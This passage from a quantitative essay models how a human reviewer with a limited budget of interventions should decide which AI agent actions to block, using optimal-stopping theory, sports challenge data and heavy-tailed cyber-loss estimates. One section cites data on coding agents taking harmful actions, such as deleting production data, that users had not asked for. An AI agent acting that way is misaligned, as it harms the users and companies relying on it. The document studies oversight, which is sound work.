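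A company could copy the sporting rule by giving a reviewer back her block whenever it proves justified. This would work only for limits on the blocks themselves, such as how many needless interruptions the agents' users will tolerate. It wouldn't restore the nine minutes she spent on the review. Somebody would also have to establish that she was right. Hawk-Eye takes 20 to 30 seconds to check a tennis line call, but after a reviewer blocks an action, it may be hard to prove that the action would have caused harm.

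### Do players save challenges for the moments that matter?

Abramitzky and colleagues studied umpires' records of challenges at 35 men's tennis tournaments between 2006 and 2008, and their main analysis uses 2,008 challenges. The records omit points that players did not challenge, so the researchers used success rates to infer how readily players challenged. Players who challenge on weaker evidence lose more of their challenges, so a low success rate in some situation suggests that players challenge more readily there.

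Players won 56 percent of their challenges when one side led a game 40–0, where a single point rarely matters much, and 33 percent at 40–40. They won 39 percent in regular games and 27 percent in tiebreaks, the deciding games of close sets. Success rates were also higher when players had one challenge left than when they had more, and when more of the set remained to be played. The rule predicts all of these differences. The inference assumes that close calls are equally hard to judge at every stage of a match, which might not be true when players are tired or nervous.

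Abramitzky and colleagues then computed the best possible strategy. Having challenges raised a player's chance of winning the match by about 1.6 percentage points, and actual play captured 97 percent of the available benefit. Players who challenged equally often but didn't favor important points would have captured 75 percent. Under other assumptions, the 97 percent estimate ranged from 89 to nearly 100 percent, and the 75 percent estimate ranged from 57 to 92.

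The 97 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because saving a challenge for later was never worth much. The researchers estimate that a player who challenged every close call until they ran out of challenges would also have done quite well.

Baseball is a harder test because tracking data also cover the calls nobody challenged. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues built their policy from games in the first part of the 2026 season and applied it to 983 later games. They assumed players misjudge a pitch's location by a few inches and estimated the size of that error from the players' decisions.

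| Per game, both teams together | Players | Computed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Share of challenges that succeed | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Failed challenges | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Average value of a corrected call, in runs | 0.180 | 0.199 |
| Runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |

Players recovered 84 percent of the runs the policy would have. As in tennis, they challenged too rarely. The policy's challenges fail more often, but it still recovers more runs, partly because it makes a few more corrections and partly because those corrections are more valuable. However, this comparison counts runs, and teams want wins, so a team that gives up some runs to keep a challenge for a tied ninth inning may be acting sensibly.

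Someone who saw every pitch perfectly would have recovered 1.347 runs. Better rationing would therefore have gained players 0.084 runs a game, and perfect eyesight about ten times as much, so players lost more from not knowing which calls were wrong than from poor rationing.

It is less clear whether baseball players respond to the number of challenges left. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* covers 4,452 challenges from the first months of the season. Teams that still had both challenges won 60 percent of their challenges in the first inning and 36 percent in the ninth, which fits a cutoff that falls as time runs out. Teams with one left won 46 percent in the ninth, so they seem to have been more careful. But in the fifth and sixth innings, the number left made little difference to the success rate.

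*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines 146,725 baseball calls that a team could have challenged. When calls looked equally likely to be wrong based on the information available to players, teams with one challenge left contested them almost as often as teams with two. The gap was clearer only when a challenge already looked likely to succeed. Players also let many clear errors stand. When the umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged 19 to 30 percent of the time, and catchers and pitchers 31 to 65 percent.

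Players also respond unevenly to high stakes. Baseball Reference sorts challenges into five bands by how much the situation could swing the game. The success rate was 46.5 percent in the highest band and between 51 and 57 percent in the other four, with no steady decline among them. Success varied more with the count. Players won 59 percent of challenges on the first pitch to a batter and 38 percent with a full count, when the next ball or strike ends his turn. Players may react much more to stakes they can see at a glance than to ones they would have to calculate.

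The playoffs raised the stakes of nearly every call, but if all gains grow by the same factor, the rule for when to challenge doesn't change. *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* (Blum, 2026) reports 4.8 challenges a game with a 59 percent success rate in the first 25 playoff games, compared with 4.3 a game and 54 percent in the regular season. With only 121 playoff challenges, the difference in success rate could easily be chance. Winning more challenges also lets teams make more of them, so the higher number per game doesn't show that players became bolder.

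Abramitzky and colleagues suspect that players in both sports challenge too rarely because they fear embarrassment. Commentators mock bad challenges and admire a high success rate, though a high rate can mean that a player contests only obvious errors. A reviewer could likewise intervene too rarely if her manager judges her by the share of her blocks that prove justified, because she can raise that share by letting doubtful actions through.

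### Modest stakes and quick answers

People in all three settings adjust to scarcity to some degree, and reviewers of AI agents will probably do so too. But none of the settings shows whether people can wait for a rare and very large gain. In the tennis data, reversing a challenged call changed the chance of winning the match by 5.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. An exponential distribution has equal mean and standard deviation, so the tennis gains are close to light-tailed, and no point can be worth more than the whole match. Under a power law with α of 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite. A caseworker facing gains that uneven would need more patience than any sport requires.

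Players also get practice that reviewers lack. Abramitzky and colleagues attribute players' good results partly to frequent decisions with quick, informative feedback. A reviewer might work for years without seeing the one action she was saving her reviews for, and a year without such an action would look the same whether her cutoff was right or far too low. Pokharel and colleagues suggest looking for the patience their model predicts in intensive care triage, where a rare override can prevent a disaster. Such a study would need records of patients for whom doctors considered an exception but decided against it, as well as those who received one.

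## Setting the cutoff when possible harms have a light or a heavy tail

An AI agent can do extreme harm, such as wiping a customer database. How much that possibility should change a reviewer's cutoff depends on how many interventions she has left. If she has one left, the weight of the tail changes the best cutoff a great deal. If she has fifty, it hardly changes which actions she should stop, but it determines how much of the total harm those fifty interventions prevent.

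Both results depend on favorable assumptions. The reviewer knows exactly how much harm each action would do before she decides whether to intervene. Harms are independent draws from one known distribution with a finite average. Blocking an action has no downside, so the gain from an intervention equals the harm it averts. Under these assumptions, she reviews only the actions she will block, so a review and an override are the same thing.

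### One intervention left

Let v(n) be the harm that a single intervention will avert on average if *n* actions are still to come and the reviewer uses it as well as she can. She should stop the current action if its harm X exceeds v(n), because v(n) is what she gives up by acting now. One more action ahead adds the average amount by which that action beats waiting:

v(n+1) − v(n) = E[(X − v(n))+].

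This is the caseworker's equation with a budget of one. The cutoff rises with *n*, and the important comparison is between how fast it rises and how quickly large harms become rare.

Kennedy and Kertz (1991), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of the Reward Sequence in the Optimal Stopping*, found the answer for long horizons. They multiplied *n* by the probability of stopping the current action and proved that the product approaches a limit that depends only on the tail. The limit is 1 for tails of the exponential type, 1 − 1/α for power laws with α above 1, and 1 + 1/α for harms that cannot exceed some ceiling. (For harms with a ceiling, α measures how quickly they thin out just below it. Uniform harms have α = 1, so their limit is 2.)

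With 10,000 actions to come, a reviewer facing exponential harms should stop the current action if it is among the worst 1 in 10,000. The cutoff is the worst 1 in 20,000 at α = 2, 1 in 30,000 at α = 1.5, and 1 in 110,000 at α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, she starts the day waiting for an action that occurs about once in eleven days.

The power-law limit takes only a few lines to derive. Let the smallest harm be 1, so that the chance of exceeding *x* is x^(−α). The average excess over a cutoff *v*, counting zero when the harm falls short, is the area under the tail beyond *v*, which is v^(1−α)/(α−1). The equation becomes

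v(n+1) − v(n) = v(n)^(1−α)/(α−1),

which Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn, in *Maximizing Expected Value with Two Stage Stopping Rules*, also use as their starting point for Pareto harms. When *n* is large the steps are small, and one can treat the left-hand side as a slope, dv/dn. Multiplying both sides by v^(α−1) and integrating gives v^α/α ≈ n/(α−1), so

v(n)^α ≈ αn/(α−1).

The chance that a harm exceeds this cutoff is v(n)^(−α), which equals (1 − 1/α)/n. For exponential harms with an average of 1, the average excess is e^(−v). The same method then gives e^v ≈ n, so the chance of exceeding the cutoff is about 1/n.

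If harms are exponentially distributed, those above the cutoff v exceed it on average by the mean of the distribution, however high v is. Under a power law with exponent α, the average excess is v/(α−1), which is twice the cutoff when α = 1.5. Saving an intervention for a rarer, larger harm is therefore much more worthwhile under a power law.

The limits describe long horizons. For shorter ones, the equation gives these probabilities of stopping the current action:

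| Actions still to come | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.368 | 0.250 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 0.258 | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.0097 | 0.0049 | 0.0033 |

With one action still to come, the cutoff is the average harm in every column. Half of uniform harms are above their average, but fewer than a fifth of the Pareto harms with α = 1.5 are. With four to come, the reviewer should stop 16 percent of exponential harms and under 7 percent of those Pareto harms. The limit of 1/n gives 25 percent for the exponential case, so it is inaccurate for the last few actions of a day, though it is close with a hundred to come.

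Over a long horizon, the reviewer should stop the same share of all actions even if most of them are harmless. If only one action in a hundred can do any harm, she keeps to that share by using a lower cutoff in dollars. She also doesn't need to solve the equation exactly, because Kennedy and Kertz showed that any sequence of cutoffs with the right limit does as well as the best one in the long run.

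Their result also qualifies the two-period comparison, in which a lognormal distribution with a wide spread required more waiting than a power law with α = 2. But the lognormal has a tail of the exponential type in this classification, so its limit is 1, and over a long enough horizon the power law requires the stricter percentile. That horizon may be very long, because some distributions approach their limits slowly.

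### When the intervention gets used

If λ is the limit, the reviewer acts with probability of about λ/*n* when *n* actions remain. Multiplying her chances of not acting gives the probability that she still has her intervention when a fraction *s* of the day remains, which is s^λ. Averaging this over the day shows that she uses it, on average, a fraction 1/(1+λ) of the way through. Lustri, Sofronov and Entwistle derived this formula in *On Asymptotics of Optimal Stopping Times* and checked it against simulations with up to 1,000 observations.

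| Harms | Average moment of use, in a day of 10,000 actions | Chance she still has it when 1,000 actions remain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | action 3,333 | 1% |
| Exponential | action 5,000 | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | action 6,667 | 32% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | action 7,500 | 46% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | action 9,167 | 81% |

With exponential harms, the reviewer is equally likely to use her intervention at any point in the day. Of these distributions, only the one with a ceiling on harm makes her more likely to use it early than late.

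When a reviewer uses her intervention varies widely around these averages. The standard deviation is 29 percent of the day for exponential harms and about the same for α = 2 and α = 1.5. Her manager can therefore learn almost nothing about whether she applied the right rule from seeing her use the intervention at ten in the morning.

The reviewer may also not know how many actions are coming. Entwistle and Sofronov (2025), in *Full information problem with random horizon*, handle this by discounting the value of waiting by the chance that another action will come. If every action has the same small chance of being the day's last, the cutoff stays constant because the reviewer's prospects are the same at every action she reaches. For uniform harms and an expected 10,000 actions, she should stop the worst 1 in 71 under their formula. If she knew that exactly 10,000 were coming, she would begin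 by stopping only the worst 1 in 5,000.

The same reasoning changes the rule much less when tails are heavy. For exponential harms, the cutoff moves from the worst 1 in 10,000 to about the worst 1 in 1,400. For a power law with α = 1.5, it moves only from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 20,000. Uniform harms near the ceiling are all nearly the same size, so a reviewer who might run out of time loses little by settling for one of them. Settling early loses much more under a power law because the largest harms differ widely in size.

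### The cost of assuming the wrong tail

Suppose harms follow a power law, but the reviewer stops actions as often as she should under an exponential distribution. With *n* actions left, she stops the current one if it is among the worst 1 in *n*, which means its harm exceeds n^(1/α). Let u(n) be the average harm she averts.

With probability 1/n she acts now, and otherwise she continues with n − 1 actions left. Actions above the cutoff contribute α/(α−1) × n^(1/α − 1) on average, counting all others as zero. So

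u(n) = (1 − 1/n) u(n−1) + α/(α−1) × n^(1/α − 1).

Multiplying by *n* turns this into a sum that is easy to add up:

n·u(n) − (n−1)·u(n−1) = α/(α−1) × n^(1/α).

Adding the right-hand sides from 1 to *n*, and replacing the sum by an integral, gives n·u(n) ≈ α/(α−1) × α/(α+1) × n^(1+1/α). Therefore

u(n) ≈ α²/(α²−1) × n^(1/α).

The best rule averts v(n) ≈ [α/(α−1)]^(1/α) × n^(1/α). The powers of *n* cancel, and the share of the value that the reviewer keeps is

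[α²/(α²−1)] / [α/(α−1)]^(1/α).

She loses about 6 percent at α = 2, 13 percent at α = 1.5 and 35 percent at α = 1.1. As α approaches 1, the loss approaches half. Kong and Murthy (2026) obtain the same two constants in *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* for every distribution whose tail behaves like a power law, even if the middle of the distribution does not.

Over a working day of 10,000 actions, wrongly assuming a heavy tail can lead to losses as large as those from wrongly assuming a light one. A reviewer who applies the rule for α = 1.5 to exponential harms loses about 9 percent. With the rule for α = 1.1 she loses about 40 percent, largely because she often reaches the last action with her intervention unused. These losses shrink slowly toward zero as the horizon grows, but the losses from wrongly assuming a light tail do not.

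These losses are for a reviewer who knows how rare each harm is and is wrong only about how picky to be. She does far worse if she takes the cutoff in dollars from the wrong distribution. Suppose harms follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1, so that they average $3. If she knows the average but wrongly assumes an exponential distribution, she calculates a cutoff of $3 × ln(10,000), or about $28. One action in 145 exceeds that, so she will probably spend her intervention within the first few hundred actions. The harm she averts will average $83, over 90 percent less than the $966 she would have averted with the best rule.

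A cutoff stated as a percentile avoids the worst of this. It still requires a way to recognize a 1-in-30,000 action, and ranking each action against those seen so far isn't enough. *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities* (2026) proves that no rule based only on such rankings can match the best rule when harms follow a Pareto distribution. A rule that also estimates α from the sizes of the harms as they arrive can match it over a long horizon.

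At α = 1.5, the right rule averts about 78 percent of the harm that someone who could see the whole day in advance would avert with one intervention. Assaf and colleagues study a chooser who may pick two items and keep the better one. In their calculations, the second pick always closes at least 78 percent of the gap between a single pick and perfect foresight. If actions can wait, a reviewer would be in a similar position if she could pause one, watch what else came up, and later release it to stop something worse.

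### Fifty interventions and ten thousand actions

With a larger budget, the reviewer no longer has to guess how bad the single worst action will be. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (Zhang, 2026) describes how someone with foresight and *k* choices left would compare the current item with the *k*-th largest of those still to come. For *k* = 1 this is the largest, which varies enormously from day to day when tails are heavy. For *k* = 50 it is the fiftieth largest of 10,000, and its position in the distribution is fairly predictable because the number of actions in the worst 0.5 percent of the distribution averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7.

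So when the budget and the horizon are both large, the best cutoff approaches the level of harm that a share K/T of actions exceeds, whether the tail is light or heavy. In the running example, the reviewer should stop the worst 0.5 percent of actions. The tail affects only the dollar value of the cutoff, which is 5.3 times the average harm for an exponential distribution and 11.4 times for a power law with α = 1.5.

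As the day goes on, she can recalculate the cutoff with the simple rule that Bray studied, which is to stop the current action if it is among the worst k/n, where *k* interventions and *n* actions are left. His argument depends on mistakes near the cutoff adding little harm, and with fifty interventions this remains true even when some harms are very large. At α = 1.5, the fiftieth-worst action of a day is typically only about 1 percent more harmful than the fifty-first, so confusing the two makes little difference. The large gaps are at the top of the ranking, where on half of all days the worst action does at least 1.6 times the harm of the second worst, but she stops both of these because they are far above the cutoff.

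Kong and Murthy give a recursion for the best rule with any number of choices when many more items are still to come. For an exponential tail, the best rule is exactly k/n in the long run. For power laws it is stricter, and the recursion gives these values:

| Interventions left | Exponential: stop the worst | Power law, α = 1.5 | Power law, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in *n* | 0.33 in *n* | 0.09 in *n* |
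| 2 | 2 in *n* | 1.05 in *n* | 0.58 in *n* |
| 6 | 6 in *n* | 4.6 in *n* | 3.9 in *n* |
| 10 | 10 in *n* | 8.4 in *n* | 7.6 in *n* |
| 50 | 50 in *n* | 48 in *n* | 47 in *n* |

At the start of the day, with 50 interventions and 10,000 actions, the cutoffs in the three columns stop the worst 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47 percent of actions, differences no reviewer could detect in practice. With one intervention left, the first and last columns differ by a factor of eleven.

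This is why the single-intervention problem returns near the end of the horizon. A reviewer who spends her budget at an even pace will have about one intervention left when 200 actions remain. The ratio of interventions to actions is still 0.5 percent, as it was in the morning, but at α = 1.5 the best rule now stops only the worst 0.17 percent of actions. Arlotto and Gurvich found that when values come from a short fixed list, a chooser needs to know little more than the ratio of budget to remaining time. With heavy tails, that ratio is no longer enough to set the cutoff for the last few interventions.

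The reviewer with six examinations left late in the afternoon is close to that point. If 1,500 actions remain and she could see their harms, dividing six by 1,500 would have her stop the worst 0.40 percent. She should be somewhat stricter and stop only the worst 0.31 percent at α = 1.5, or the worst 0.26 percent at α = 1.1.

Ignoring this correction loses little value over a whole day. Kong and Murthy compared the k/n rule with the best rule for every power law with a finite average. In the worst case, the k/n rule kept 50 percent of the best rule's value with one choice, 83 percent with five, 91 percent with ten and 98 percent with fifty. They also warn that if the number of items grows faster than the budget, the shortfall in dollars keeps growing even while it stays a small percentage of the best rule's value.

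A cutoff that stays fixed all day is simpler still. *Optimal Revenue Guarantees for Pricing in Large Markets* (2021) studies such rules, which accept the first *k* items above one fixed level. According to Kong and Murthy, a well-chosen level guarantees roughly 1 − 1/√(2πk) of what perfect foresight would deliver. For fifty choices that is about 94 percent, compared with 98 percent for the k/n rule. A company might accept the loss for a rule that staff can remember, provided that it knows the distribution well enough to choose the level. If the level is too low, the fifty interventions run out early in the day, and a fixed cutoff does not adjust to prevent this as the k/n rule does.

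The percentile rule works less well when harms are either trivial or serious, with nothing in between, and the budget equals the expected number of serious ones. The percentile then falls in the gap. On roughly half of all days there are more serious actions than interventions, and on the others the reviewer has interventions left over that could have been used on the worse trivial actions. Each resulting mistake adds the whole width of the gap to the shortfall, because there are no harms of intermediate size. Zhang proved that for a gap between two uniform clusters, the best possible shortfall grows like the square of the logarithm of the horizon, compared with the logarithm itself when there is no gap. Both grow slowly, but a company whose agents' actions are either trivial or serious should want a budget comfortably above the number of serious actions it expects.

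### What the fifty interventions are worth

The tail matters much more for how much harm the budget prevents. Under a power law with a minimum harm of 1, the worst fraction *p* of actions lies above the cutoff t = p^(−1/α). These actions contribute p × t to the average harm from the part of each harm up to the cutoff and t^(1−α)/(α−1) from the part above it, for a total of α/(α−1) × p^(1 − 1/α). Dividing by the average harm, α/(α−1), gives their share of all harm, p^(1 − 1/α). For exponential harms with an average of 1, the cutoff is −ln p, the two parts are −p ln p and *p*, and the share is p(1 − ln p).

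For *p* = 0.5 percent, these formulas give the earlier shares of 3 percent (exponential), 17 percent (α = 1.5) and 62 percent (α = 1.1). Having to choose in sequence reduces these shares only slightly. Kong and Murthy calculate that the best rule with fifty choices achieves at least 98.7 percent of what perfect foresight would.

However, the figures assume that every action does some harm. If only a tenth of the agents' actions can, the fifty interventions cover the worst 5 percent of the harmful ones, and the shares change considerably:

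| Share of total harm averted | All actions do some harm | 1 in 10 does | 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3% | 20% | 85% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 17% | 37% | 79% |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 62% | 76% | 94% |

In the last column there are about a hundred harmful actions a day and fifty interventions, so the reviewer can stop half of them and the tail matters much less. She prevents a larger share of the harm in the exponential case than in two of the power-law cases. This is because exponential harms can be close to zero, so the milder half that she lets through adds up to very little, whereas every harm in these power laws reaches at least the minimum. A company should therefore find out how many of its agents' actions can do harm before it argues about α. If there are fewer than fifty a day and the reviewer can identify them, she can stop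 them all.

Suppose again that every action does some harm, and the company doubles its reviewers so that they can stop 100 actions a day. The share of harm averted rises from 3 to 6 percent for exponential harms, from 17 to 22 percent at α = 1.5 and from 62 to 66 percent at α = 1.1. The proportional gain is smaller for a company with heavy-tailed harms because its first few interventions already cover the worst actions. However, each extra intervention still averts more harm relative to the average, about 9 times the average harm at α = 1.5 compared with about 5 times for exponential harms.

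These are long-run shares, and at α = 1.1 they take a very long time to emerge. A company with 10,000 agent actions a day has 3.65 million a year. Actions so harmful that they occur less than once a year account for under 1 percent of all harm at α = 1.5, but about a quarter at α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, most years will therefore have less harm than the average, and the intervention budget will seem less valuable than it is.

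## Estimating the tail, and what to do when average harm is infinite or harm cannot be undone

The best cutoff for a single intervention depends heavily on α, and it exists only if α is above 1. The closest available measurements are of losses from data breaches and other cyber incidents. Several of these give an α below 1, but the one study that measures losses in money finds an α slightly above 1.

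### Measured tails of comparable losses

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 data breaches between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States, and measured each by the number of people whose personal records were lost. Above about 70,000 people, the sizes follow a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The tail looked the same in businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions, and its shape did not change as the number of breaches rose steeply. With such a small α, total losses grow faster than time even if breaches arrive at a constant rate. Doubling the number of years covered multiplies the total number of people affected by about 2.7, because a longer period is more likely to include a giant breach.

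In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) repeated the analysis with 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. They found an even heavier tail, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, but also a maximum breach size, which was about 200 million records and growing. These large breaches made up less than a tenth of all events but 99 percent of the lost records. The researchers had to leave out nearly 40 percent of the events in the databases because the sizes of those events were unknown.

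The most recent estimate comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that hit at least two organizations. They measured each incident by the number of organizations that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. The result corresponds to an α of 0.74, so an incident ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. They estimate that an incident 100 times larger than the biggest in their data happens about once in 206 years, but this figure has a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled versions of the data.

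In Henderson and colleagues' tests, a lognormal distribution fit slightly better than a power law on average, though not significantly. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) also mentions research that fits breach sizes with lognormal distributions, which always have a finite average.

All three estimates count people or organizations, and the tail for money may be lighter. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power *c*, the tail index for money is α/*c*. If ten times as many records cost only five times as much, *c* is about 0.7, and an α of 0.7 for records becomes 1.0 for money. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. A company that uses an α from this literature should check what the researchers counted.

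### Severity grades for AI agents

For AI agents there is a severity scale but no record of losses in dollars. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares coding-agent sessions in which the user approves each action that needs permission with sessions in which an automatic classifier checks the agent's actions. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A 0 means a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

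Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic classifier. The gap held at every level of severity. All the sessions had already been flagged and came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so neither percentage is the rate for ordinary sessions. The two groups of users may also have been doing different work.

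The company can't estimate α from these grades, because they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose the share of sessions at or above a grade halves with each step up the scale. If each step means ten times as much damage, α is about 0.3. If each step means twice as much, α is 1, and if it means 1.5 times as much, α is 1.7. The scale also ends at 10, where the tail matters most. To estimate α, the company would need a rough figure for the damage from each incident, such as hours of repair, lost sales and payments to customers.

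### Estimating α from a list of losses

The usual way to estimate the tail exponent α is the Hill estimator, published in 1975. If losses above a threshold *u* follow a power law, the natural logarithm of loss/*u* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Choose the threshold *u* and keep the *k* losses above it.
2. Divide each of these losses by *u* and take the natural logarithm.
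3. Average the *k* logarithms. This is the estimate of 1/α.
4. Divide 1 by that average.

For example, a company might set a threshold of $10,000 and record five losses above it, of $12,000, $15,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $150,000. Dividing each loss by the threshold and taking natural logarithms gives 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.71. Their average is 1.08, and its reciprocal, 0.93, is the estimate of α. Without the $150,000 loss, the estimate would be 1.50. The average loss is finite only if α is above 1, so this one incident changes the company's estimate of its average loss from finite to infinite.

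For larger samples the standard error is about α/√k. With 25 large losses and an estimate of 1.5, it is 0.3, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. Suppose 10,000 actions are still to come and the reviewer has one intervention left. At the top of that interval, the reviewer should use it only on an action among the worst 1 in 19,000. At the bottom, average harm is infinite and there is no usable cutoff. To exclude an infinite average, the company would need 35 large losses if its estimate were 1.5, about 140 if it were 1.2, and about 465 if it were 1.1. Few companies have that many serious incidents on file.

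The choice of threshold is another source of error. A threshold set too low includes losses that don't follow the power law, while one set too high leaves too few losses for a reliable estimate. Maillart and Sornette found that data breaches depart from the power law when they affect fewer than about 70,000 people, probably because many small breaches are missing from the databases.

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) shows how much an estimate of α can depend on the method. It analyzes the money lost in about 61,000 cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie between 2015 and 2019, most of them from individuals. A model of the whole distribution gives an α of 1.24 for losses above about €10,000, with a 95 percent range of 1.21 to 1.26. The Hill estimator gives 1.04 above the same threshold. The study's interval for the Hill estimate corresponds to an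 α between about 0.7 and 1.8, which includes values that imply an infinite average loss. That interval looks too wide, because about 2,000 complaints lie above the threshold, and with that many the formula gives about 1.00 to 1.09. But this narrower interval doesn't overlap the range from the first method. So even 2,000 large losses don't settle α to within 0.1, and the narrow ranges account only for sampling error, not for errors in the model.

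### Stopping without knowing the distribution

A reviewer can also skip estimating α and compare each action only with those she has already seen. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* (Goldenshluger and Zeevi, 2019) studies such a rule for a single choice. The rule uses only the ranks of the values and maximizes the chance of picking one of the *k* largest. For long sequences, the chance of missing the top *k* is roughly 0.717 to the power *k*, so aiming for the top ten succeeds about 96 percent of the time.

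How good this is depends on how much the ten worst actions differ in harm. In a day of 10,000 actions, the worst typically does about 1.4 times the harm of the tenth worst if harms are exponential, and nearly six times if they follow a power law with α = 1.5. Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that for bounded tails and tails of the exponential type, a suitable version of their rule averts nearly as much harm over a long horizon as someone with perfect foresight would. For power laws, no rule can do this, even when the reviewer knows the distribution exactly.

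So the reviewer loses little by not knowing the distribution when tails are light. When they are heavy, she can use a rule that also estimates α as she goes, but its guarantee, like Goldenshluger and Zeevi's results, holds only when average harm is finite.

### What fails when the average is infinite

As in the caseworker's two-period case, if the average harm is infinite, so is the cutoff for intervening, however many actions are still to come. Over a day of 10,000 actions, a reviewer with one intervention would save it for the last action, and so would stop the day's worst action one time in 10,000.

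This policy is absurd, but comparing averages doesn't show why. Suppose she instead stops the first action that is among the worst 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of actions left. She then has about a 53 percent chance of stopping the day's worst action, compared with about 58 percent under the best possible rule for that goal. The average harm she averts is infinite under all three policies, so they are equal by that measure. But once she has a particular action in front of her, its harm is finite and the average from waiting is infinite, so she maximizes the average by waiting.

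When the reviewer has several interventions, the formula fails in another way, because the cutoff is the difference between two infinite values, which is undefined.

This is less serious when the budget is large. The *k*-th largest harm of a day has a finite average whenever *k* times α is above 1. At α = 0.7, the average harm is infinite for the day's worst action but finite for the second worst, so a second intervention has a finite value to someone who knows the day's harms in advance. The rule of stopping actions among the worst k/n doesn't use an average. With 50 interventions, 10,000 actions and visible harms, it stops the day's worst action about 98 percent of the time for any α. It misses mainly when all 50 interventions are used before the worst action comes, which happens about one day in 51.

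### Capping the harm

No real loss is infinite, so it is natural to count any harm above some ceiling as equal to the ceiling. Reinsurers do something similar. According to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, they offer only limited cover when α is 1 or less, so that their own average loss is finite. Earthquakes, it reports, have an α between about 0.9 and 1.1.

A cap always gives the reviewer a cutoff. If the smallest harm is 1 and the cap is *M*, the average harm for any α other than 1 is

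1 + (M^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

In the case of two actions and one intervention, this average is the cutoff for the first action.

| Cap on harm | Cutoff, α = 0.7 | Chance of stopping the first action | Cutoff, α = 1.5 | Chance of stopping the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 11% | 2.9 | 20% |
| 1 million | 208 | 2% | 3.0 | 19% |
| 1 billion | 1,668 | 0.6% | 3.0 | 19% |

At α = 1.5, the company can choose almost any high cap without changing what the reviewer does. But at α = 0.7, raising the cap from a thousand to a million makes the cutoff nearly nine times higher, and past losses contain little information about which cap is right.

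A measured maximum is better than an invented one, but the estimated average still depends heavily on it. Wheatley and colleagues calculate an average large breach of 3.1 million records in one version of their model, with α = 0.47 and a maximum of 152 million records. Doubling the maximum would raise that average to about 4.5 million. They also expected the maximum to grow by half within five years, so a company using their figure would soon have had to revise it.

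A low cap also gives the worst harms the same value. With α = 0.7 and a cap of 1,000, about 79 of a day's 10,000 actions reach the cap, and the rule treats them as equally harmful. A company might cap harm at its total worth because that is the most it can lose, although its customers could lose more. A cap meant to represent all harm has to include the customers' losses.

### Changing the objective

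Instead of capping harm, the company can try to minimize the chance that any loss above a set size, say $1 million, gets through. If the reviewer can see harms in advance, she should stop every action above $1 million until she runs out of interventions, and never use one on a smaller harm. She has no reason to wait for something worse, because if two such actions come and she has one intervention, one of them gets through whichever she stops. The cutoff stays at $1 million however much time or however many interventions she has left.

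Under this objective, the company can check its budget with a count. If an average of 30 such actions come each day, independently of one another, more than 50 will come on about 0.03 percent of days. With an average of 40, that rises to about 5 percent, and with an average of 50, to about 46 percent. The company needs to know how often losses exceed $1 million, but not by how much.

Usually the reviewer will know only the probability that an action causes such a loss. When these probabilities are small, the chance of a disaster is roughly their sum over the actions nobody stops, so the gain from stopping an action is roughly that action's probability. This gain can't exceed 1, so its average is always finite and the caseworker's moving cutoff works again. The drawback is that a loss of $1.1 million counts the same as a loss of $1 billion, and a loss of $900,000 doesn't count at all. This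 makes sense if losing $1 million would bankrupt the company, but much less sense otherwise.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent of days. A company that could survive an ordinary bad day but not a terrible one has a good reason to minimize it. But when the average loss is infinite, this measure is infinite too. Under a power law with tail exponent α above 1, losses above any level average α/(α − 1) times that level, which is 3 times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

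Conditional value at risk also makes the reviewer's rule more complicated, because the cutoff now depends on the damage already done that day. The caseworker's cutoff does not depend on past gains or losses. Under the new rule, every further dollar lost counts in full on a day that is already among the worst, while a small loss on a quiet day may not count at all.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

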